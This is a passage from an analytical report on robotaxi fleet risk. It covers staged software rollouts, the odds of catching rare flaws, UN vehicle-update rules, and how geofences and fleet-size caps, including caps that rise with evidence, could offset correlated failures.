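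Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Computers that crash whenever they start cannot easily download a correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers online and running Falcon was back to about 99 percent of its usual level.

CrowdStrike stopped its Falcon program from reading past the end of the list, added tests with a specific value in every position, and began testing every new set of rules instead of relying on an earlier test of the same type of rules. New rules now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a pause after each step to collect data. Customers can also decide when and where to install them.

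A robotaxi company would make the equivalent mistake if it released new driving software in stages but sent a map correction or a changed speed setting to every car at once.

### What a small test group saves

Suppose an update contains a flaw that triggers once every 100,000 miles on average, and each car drives 150 miles a day. By the rule of three, engineers who want a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event need

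Miles required = 3 ÷ failure rate per mile

or 300,000 miles in this case. (At that distance they should expect three events, and the chance of seeing none is about 5 percent.) Suppose also that the company recognises the problem only after driving those 300,000 miles, and then needs 14 days to diagnose it and halt the release.

| | 100 cars | 4,488 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per day | 15,000 | 673,200 |
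| Time to drive 300,000 miles | 20 days | About 11 hours |
| Expected events in that time | 3 | 3 |
| Expected events in the next 14 days | 2 | 94 |
| Total | 5 | 97 |

Releasing an update to 100 cars first reduces the number of events after engineers detect a problem, from about 94 across the full fleet to about two. It doesn't reduce the number before detection, because engineers need the same mileage to detect the problem either way.

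A company that can roll back a bad update quickly gains less from staging. If it did so within a day and looked for the cause later, the full fleet would have about 10 events instead of 97. But a quick rollback doesn't help against a shock that hits many cars at once. If a flaw made 1 percent of cars crash the first time they drove in heavy rain, a storm could cause about 45 crashes in the full fleet before anyone reacted, compared with one in the test group.

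### How rare a flaw can a trial reveal?

A trial can easily miss flaws that matter to a large fleet. The table assumes that 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day for 20 days, and that one event is enough to reveal the flaw.

| The flaw triggers once every | Chance of seeing it in 20 days | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 100,000 miles | 95% | 20 |
| 1 million miles | 26% | 200 |
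| 10 million miles | 3% | 2,000 |

Expanding the release in stages makes the company more likely to see a flaw. If it follows the 20-day trial with two weeks on 1,000 cars, the two stages together cover 2.4 million miles, and the chance of seeing a flaw that triggers once every million miles rises from 26 to 91 percent.

Some of the flaws behind real recalls caused incidents even more rarely. Waymo linked its school-bus flaw to one citation per 1.5 million miles, so 100 cars would have needed about 300 days to have a 95 percent chance of receiving one. Engineers might have found the flaw much sooner by reviewing every encounter with a school bus, since most violations probably led to no citation. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in which its car dragged a pedestrian would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so 100 cars would have needed between five and 55 years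 to have the same chance of one.

### Triggers that do not occur during the trial

Testing an update on more cars does not help if a citywide event triggers the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has a large blackout once every five years on average. The chance of one during a 20-day trial is about 1 percent, whether the company tests 100 cars or 4,000. For a 95 percent chance, the trial would have to last about 15 years.

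Some faults appear only in a large fleet, so a small trial can make a system look safer than it is. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for overloaded remote workers. A trial with a hundred cars might not have revealed this weakness, even if a blackout had occurred during it. Those cars would have sent far fewer requests than the 829 cars in the affected area, and the workers could probably have answered them promptly.

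A company can look for such faults by simulating the events that trigger them. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley and coauthors proposed that officials require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A drill could send thousands of artificial requests to the remote-help service in an hour, but it would test only the emergencies its designers had imagined.

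Where the test cars drive also affects which faults a trial can reveal. If all 100 drive in Phoenix, they will meet little snow and few steep hills. Spreading them across every city where the company operates would expose them to more kinds of road and weather, but leave fewer cars in each place. If the update mishandles dates, the test cars could also fail together on a day after the trial has ended.

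### When a trial delays an urgent repair

Staging a repair leaves the known flaw in the rest of the fleet during the trial. If the flaw causes one event every 100,000 miles and engineers test the repair on 100 cars for 20 days, the other 4,388 cars will have about 132 events in that time.

Suppose also that the repair has a 20 percent chance of introducing a new flaw as frequent and harmful as the old one. If the company installed the repair everywhere at once, the new flaw would cause about 19 events on average, which is 20 percent of the 97 calculated above. With a trial, it would cause about one. The trial would prevent 18 events from the new flaw but allow 132 from the old one.

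The result would be different if the new flaw could be much worse than the old one, or if the company could avoid the old one during the trial. Waymo avoided an old flaw in May 2026 by restricting freeway driving while it prepared a repair for construction zones. A shorter trial is another compromise. For example, Waymo installed its school-bus repair in stages over 12 days.

CrowdStrike faces a similar conflict whenever it sends out new detection rules. Each extra day of testing reduces the risk of another mass crash but leaves customers exposed for longer to the attacks the rules are meant to detect.

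### How much of the safety margin could staging replace?

Staging could remove much of the need for the extra safety margin that a regulator might require for bad updates. In the earlier calculation, shocks caused 5 percent of a fleet's harm and each hurt 100 people. If the number of people hurt is proportional to the number of cars with the update, a shock that struck a test group of 100 cars instead of the full 4,488 would hurt about two people.

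Suppose all the shocks come from bad updates and staging catches 80 percent of them (an invented figure) at this first stage. The other 20 percent still reach every car. The exponent a again measures the regulator's aversion to large accidents, and a = 1 means no aversion.

| a | Minimum k without staging | Minimum k with staging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
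| 2 | 5.95 | 2.03 |

For a regulator with a = 1.5, staging reduces the extra margin from 45 to 9 percent. Almost all of the remaining margin comes from shocks that the trial misses, so making the first group smaller would reduce it little further. A neutral regulator requires no extra margin with or without staging, but would still favor staging because it reduces average harm by about 4 percent.

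These figures apply only to shocks that an update causes. If half the shocks came from blackouts or network failures, staging could catch at most the other half.

### What companies disclose about their releases

Regulators could give a company credit for staging its releases only if they knew how it staged them, and most companies keep their release processes private. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), a paper on how to approve test vehicles, could not draw on carmakers' procedures for production vehicles because carmakers do not publish them.

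Waymo discloses more than most companies about how it tests and approves software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company tests candidate software in simulated conflicts and may change the scope or scale of its driverless service in response to the results. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. One compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases, using near misses as well as collisions. Another sets target rates for improper stops and for cars that somebody has to retrieve, based partly on how many cars Waymo plans to deploy.

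That second criterion covers much of what went wrong in San Francisco seven months later. Waymo was therefore considering fleet size and stranded cars before the blackout, but having a criterion does not ensure that engineers test it against the right event. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

Waymo also checks its predictions against road data after deployment, according to its summary of the paper (Waymo, 2025). This is the monitoring step of a staged release if only some of the cars have the new software, but once all of them have it, monitoring can only shorten the time a bad update causes harm.

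Companies can stage new services the same way they stage new software. Waymo offered freeway rides in Phoenix to its own employees before offering them to the public, according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*. Its cars still entered freeway construction zones in 2026, after the service had grown.

Tesla released FSD Beta, a test version of its driver-assistance software, widely enough that recalls covered 53,822 cars in January 2022 and 362,758 in February 2023. A test group that large no longer limits the damage much. The first recall was issued because Tesla had deliberately programmed the cars to roll through stop signs, so engineers monitoring only for departures from the intended behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

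### What the UN rules on software updates require

The main international rule on vehicle software updates is UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021. It requires a carmaker to obtain a certificate for its system of managing updates and to renew it at least every three years (UN, 2021). Before sending out an update, the carmaker must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with them. The carmaker must also assess whether the update will affect other systems needed for safe driving, and record that the update passed its tests.

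The regulation does not require a staged release, so a carmaker could comply with it and still send an update to every car at once.

Some of its provisions would still help with faults like those described above. It defines updates to include changes to configuration parameters, the kind of change that CrowdStrike did not stage. A retrained driving model also counts as a new version that needs fresh testing and a controlled update, according to a document on AI in vehicles listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. And carmakers must have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on others, which is the kind of dependence that Waymo's school-bus flaw arose from.

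The rollback rule requires that a car be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an installation fails or stops halfway. This protects a driver whose car loses power during an update, but it does not cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive badly.

The EU is phasing the regulation in between July 2022 and July 2029, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which the UN issues such regulations, so the regulation does not apply to Waymo's or Tesla's American fleets.

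A second regulation, for automated driving, is close to adoption. UN News (2026) reports that it would require audited safety management over a system's whole life. It also relies heavily on monitoring cars in service. Auditors might examine a company's test groups and stopping rules even if the regulation doesn't specifically require staged releases. The UN (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

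## Can geofences and fleet-size caps replace a stricter standard?

Geofences and fleet-size caps can replace much of the extra safety margin that a regulator might require because of shocks, including those from blackouts and storms, which staged releases usually miss. They cannot replace the basic requirement that the cars be at least as safe as human drivers. A cap also reduces safety if the fleet is much safer than human drivers, because it leads people to make some trips in human-driven cars instead.

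A geofence restricts where a fleet may drive, and similar rules restrict when, how fast or in what weather. These rules narrow the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is allowed to drive. For example, a ban on freeway driving keeps cars out of freeway construction zones, which removes those zones as a trigger for shared failures. A fleet-size cap limits how many cars any one trigger can affect, but it doesn't remove any triggers.

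### What each limit does to the margin

In the margin formula, k ≥ (1 − b) + b × Sᵃ⁻¹, a cap lowers S, the number of victims in a shock. With b = 0.05, a = 2 and S = 100, the minimum k is 5.95. If a cap halves the fleet and a shock then hurts half as many people, the requirement becomes

k ≥ 0.95 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45

The share of harm that comes in shocks, b, stays at 0.05 because the smaller fleet also has half as many ordinary crashes.

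A geofence lowers b instead. If it removes half the shocks and leaves the rest of the driving unchanged, b falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent and S stays at 100.

| a | Minimum k with no limit | Cap that halves S | Geofence that removes half the shocks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 2.26 |

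The cap does slightly better for a regulator who squares the number of victims, and the geofence does better at lower values of a. Even a neutral regulator would want the geofence, because it reduces average harm by 2.5 percent, while the cap leaves harm per mile unchanged.

A geofence removes only the triggers that someone anticipated. A bad update can hurt people on permitted roads, and a blackout can happen in the middle of the permitted area. Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. Cars that cannot use freeways drive more miles on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. In a wildfire, a geofence could stop robotaxis from driving passengers out of danger.

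### Why density may matter more than the national total

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo has 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas, which averages to about 300 per area. The San Francisco blackout affected an area with 829 Waymo cars, when the whole fleet was only about 3,000. A national cap of 2,500 cars could still have left all 829 in that area.

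Suppose a local blackout injures one person for every 10 robotaxis in a city. If 1,000 cars are in one city, a blackout injures 100 people, for a weighted harm of 100² = 10,000 at a = 2. If the company moves half the cars to a second city with equally frequent blackouts, there are twice as many shocks, but each injures 50 people, for a weighted harm of 2,500. The total weighted harm falls by half although the fleet is the same size. A limit on cars per city, or per square mile, therefore addresses shocks like this more directly than a limit on the national fleet.

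Spreading the cars out does not help if they share a remote-help service. In the earlier queue example, the remote workers could answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout generated 25. A cap that removed a quarter of the cars would have cut requests to about 19 a minute, so the queue would not have kept growing. Hiring enough workers to answer 26 a minute would have had the same effect without removing any cars.

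Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that the 9 November version of a Washington, DC, bill would cap each operator at 200 vehicles and let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The ratio more directly addresses what went wrong in San Francisco. The cap also doesn't limit the total number of vehicles, so ten operators could still run 2,000 cars on the same phone network.

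London officials may get similar powers. In October 2026 a London Assembly committee recommended letting the city's transport authority set fleet limits under rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

### How regulators have used these limits

Regulators have restricted robotaxi fleets several times, but seldom because of correlated risk.

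| Limit | What it restricts | Stated reason | Was the reason correlated risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2023 | Cruise: 50 cars by day, 150 by night | Recent crashes | No |
| China, April to about July 2026 | New permits and additional cars | Safety review after the Wuhan stoppage | Nearly |
| California, November 2026 | Waymo's freeway driving | Repeated entries into construction zones | Partly |
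| US federal exemption | 2,500 vehicles a year for each exemption | Vehicles do not meet existing standards | No |
| EU small-series approval | 1,500 cars of one type a year | Simpler approval for small production runs | No |

The California DMV "requested" that Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet, rather than formally ordering it to, and Cruise agreed, according to the DMV statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. The limit was to last until the DMV had finished investigating and Cruise had taken corrective action. The DMV referred to "concerning incidents", as Mission Local (2023) reported, and reserved the right to suspend Cruise's permits. One of the incidents was a collision with an emergency vehicle at about 10 pm, when the agreement still allowed three times as many cars as during daylight.

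About six weeks after the fleet cut, a single Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in the crash that led to the company's recall. Halving a fleet halves the expected number of such crashes but does not make any of them less severe. A cap is a weak remedy for scattered failures because it reduces harm only by reducing driving.

China's freeze on robotaxi expansion came closest to treating correlated failure as the problem. After about 100 Baidu cars stopped in Wuhan, authorities suspended new licences, called for a review and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The ban on adding cars in effect capped each fleet at its existing size, including those of companies whose cars had not stopped.

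Officials finished the review in late June and resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The cause of the stoppage is still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review addressed it or only delayed growth for three months.

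On 11 November 2026, the California DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations, a geofence defined by road type. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the DMV called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. The cars shared a flaw, since different ones kept making the same mistake. But the DMV was concerned about the repeated danger to work crews, and it did not mention the risk of many cars failing together.

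The order applies only in California, but Waymo's cars run the same software in other states. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Without that voluntary pause, its cars could have kept entering closed lanes in Arizona, where the first known construction-zone entries took place. A state can set a geofence only within its own borders, which is a serious limitation when the flaw is in software used across the country.

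To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrective action works. Paoletto reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so it can collect evidence about the repair while someone is there to take over.

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a two- or three-year exemption to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not fully meet US federal safety standards. It must show that these vehicles are as safe as ones that fully meet the standards, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a two-year exemption of this kind.

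Zoox needed the exemption because its cars have no steering wheels or pedals. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Waymo's current fleet does not need one. The federal limit therefore restricts Zoox, a newcomer, but not Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, although a bad update could reach every car in either fleet. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) notes that the exemption process was designed for conventional vehicles, so the 2,500 limit was not calculated with shared software in mind.

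The limit survived 2025 and 2026, but it may not last. A draft House bill would have raised it to 90,000 a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, but the vehicle-safety bill that the responsible committee passed contained no major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). NHTSA may make the limit irrelevant without Congress, because it is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver. Once this is done, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Cars without steering wheels would then have no federal cap either.

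The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles relied on small-series approval, which covers at most 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year. Small-series approval is older than robotaxis and exists mainly to spare low-volume manufacturers the full cost of approval. It leaves a gap in protection against shared flaws because the limit applies to each type separately, so a company could put the same driving software into two types of car and sell 3,000 a year. In March 2025 the European Commission announced plans to allow unlimited numbers in stages, starting with automated parking.

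### Equal safety plus operating limits

None of these regulators has responded to correlated risk by asking for a much larger k. China's mandatory standards, which take effect on 1 July 2027, require automated systems to match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The government announced this requirement, equivalent to k = 1, four months after the Wuhan stoppage. A bill in the US House would similarly require manufacturers of automated lorries to show that each vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

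Regulators instead use conditions like those in the Zoox exemption. Baker Donelson lists a ban on driving in adverse weather, remote assistants who are always available, advance notice of major software releases, and monthly reports on events such as lane departures. NHTSA can also order every vehicle to stop operating if it finds an imminent safety risk.

That last power targets flaws that exist in every copy, and it could end a run of scattered failures within hours. It would not help much in a shock that lasted only minutes. If the order made cars stop in traffic instead of finishing their trips and parking, it could itself cause a mass stoppage.

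### The cost of keeping safer cars off the road

When the DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet in 2023, the company replied that more than 100 people die on American roads every day and that its cars improved safety overall, as quoted in Highways News' *San Francisco*. Cruise's record was too short to prove that its cars improved safety, but the argument is sound for any fleet that is safer than human drivers.

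Suppose a cap removes half of a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and human drivers take over those 100 million miles. If the fleet was as safe as Waymo's, there would be about 310 more injury crashes a year. (The true cost would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home.)

In return, the cap makes shocks smaller. If a shock would injure 100 people with the full fleet and 50 with half of it, the cap is worth its cost only if such shocks would happen at least this often:

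| a | Reduction in the cost of each shock | Shocks must happen at least once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 months |
| 1.2 | 142 | 5 to 6 months |
| 1.5 | 646 | 2 years |
| 2 | 7,500 | 24 years |

Each injury crash counts as one victim here. No robotaxi failure has injured close to 100 people, which rules out a shock every few months and is hard to reconcile with one every two years. One every 24 years is possible. Halving a fleet as good as Waymo's is therefore hard to justify unless the regulator is strongly averse to large accidents.

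A cap leads to fewer additional crashes when the fleet is only slightly better than human drivers. With k = 1.35 for injury crashes, the same cut would cause about 98 additional injury crashes a year, and a regulator with a = 2 would accept the cut if shocks happened at least once every 77 years.

The best-known study of the lives lost by waiting for safer cars is *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in 2017 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver (a safety margin of k = 1.11) with policies of waiting until they were 75 percent safer (k = 4) or 90 percent safer (k = 10). In the long run, the lowest threshold saved more lives in every scenario they examined, and in many of them it saved over half a million more.

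Those totals depend on outdated assumptions. The scenarios assumed that automated cars would enter use from about 2020 and eventually do much of the nation's driving. Waymo's 3.5 million miles a week are about 0.006 percent of American driving, so delaying robotaxis today causes far fewer additional deaths each year than it did in the scenarios. The study also assumed that the cars would continue to improve. It counted each death equally, whether people died singly or together, which amounts to a = 1, so correlation could not affect the result. Kalra and Groves did warn that a backlash after a serious crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths over time.

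The comparison was about when to start deployment, so it is a stronger argument against a high k than against a cap. A regulator who insisted on k = 4 would keep every car off the road until the software reached that level. Under a cap, the first few thousand cars could start preventing crashes at a lower margin while engineers learned from the cars' mistakes.

### Caps that rise with evidence

If a cap is cheap for an unproven fleet and expensive for a proven one, it should rise as the evidence improves. The margin formula can be turned round to give the largest acceptable shock for a fleet with a measured margin of k:

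S ≤ [(k − 1 + b) ÷ b]^(1 ÷ (a − 1))

The table uses b = 0.05 and assumes, as in an earlier example, that a shock injures one person for every 40 cars.

| Measured k | Largest fleet if a = 1.5 | Largest fleet if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 2,560 | 320 |
| 2 | 17,640 | 840 |
| 3.1 | about 74,000 | 1,720 |
| 5.6 | about 346,000 | 3,720 |

Three of these margins are Waymo's: 1.35 for deaths, 3.1 in the IIHS comparison and 5.6 for injury crashes. A regulator with a = 2 could therefore set the limit from 320 to 3,720 cars, depending on which measure it considered most relevant. The formula is more useful for showing how a cap should change than for setting its level.

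Some regulators have started to use limits that can rise. NHTSA will let Zoox operate under authorizations that may expand as its technology matures. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas and got permission for 10, with a speed limit of 45 mph and no airport pickups. *Tesla Cleared For 5,000 Robotaxis In Las Vegas, But There’s A Problem*, from the entertainment site Baller Alert, has since reported clearance for the full number. If that is right, the limit rose 500-fold within four months, and ten cars could not have produced much evidence about rare failures in that time.

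A gentler rule might let a fleet double each year if nothing serious had gone wrong. The largest possible shock would then be at most about twice that of the year before. Annual doubling would take Waymo to about 8,000 cars by the end of 2027, far short of its planned 20,000. Even doubling can overwhelm a remote-help service with a fixed number of workers, so a regulator could first require a drill simulating as many requests as the larger fleet would send.

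### Who gains, and does a cap only postpone the problem?

A cap can protect companies that are already in the market. During China's freeze, a company with 1,000 cars could keep its permits, but a newcomer could get none. A cap that rises with mileage has a similar effect, because the company with the most cars collects evidence fastest. A fixed cap for each operator instead holds back the leader, which may leave a city with several suppliers of unequal safety. Caps can also protect human drivers from competition. The Washington bill combines its cap with a right for rideshare drivers to organise, so its supporters may want a small fleet for reasons unrelated to software.

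A low cap can prevent a company from collecting the evidence it needs to get the cap raised. At 50,000 miles a year per car, 200 cars would need about 22 years to drive the 222 million miles without a death that would show their death rate is below the national average. The city would have to accept evidence from elsewhere or rely on more common events, such as injury crashes and improper stops.

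The objection that caps only postpone the question is harder to answer, because a cap does not repair a flaw, and when the cap rises, the same flaw can reach more cars. Waiting is useful only if engineers learn about mass failures in the meantime, and they learn little about them from ordinary driving. To show at 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 updates causes a mass failure, a company would need about 300 updates without one, which would take 25 years at one update a month.

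The objection applies less to causes that engineers can investigate directly. Within months, a company can test its remote-help service in a drill, change how its cars behave at dark traffic signals and start releasing map corrections in stages. If a regulator waits for such work before raising the cap, the delay has a purpose and an end. The larger fleet may have the same weaknesses as the smaller one if the regulator raises the cap only because a year has passed without a disaster.
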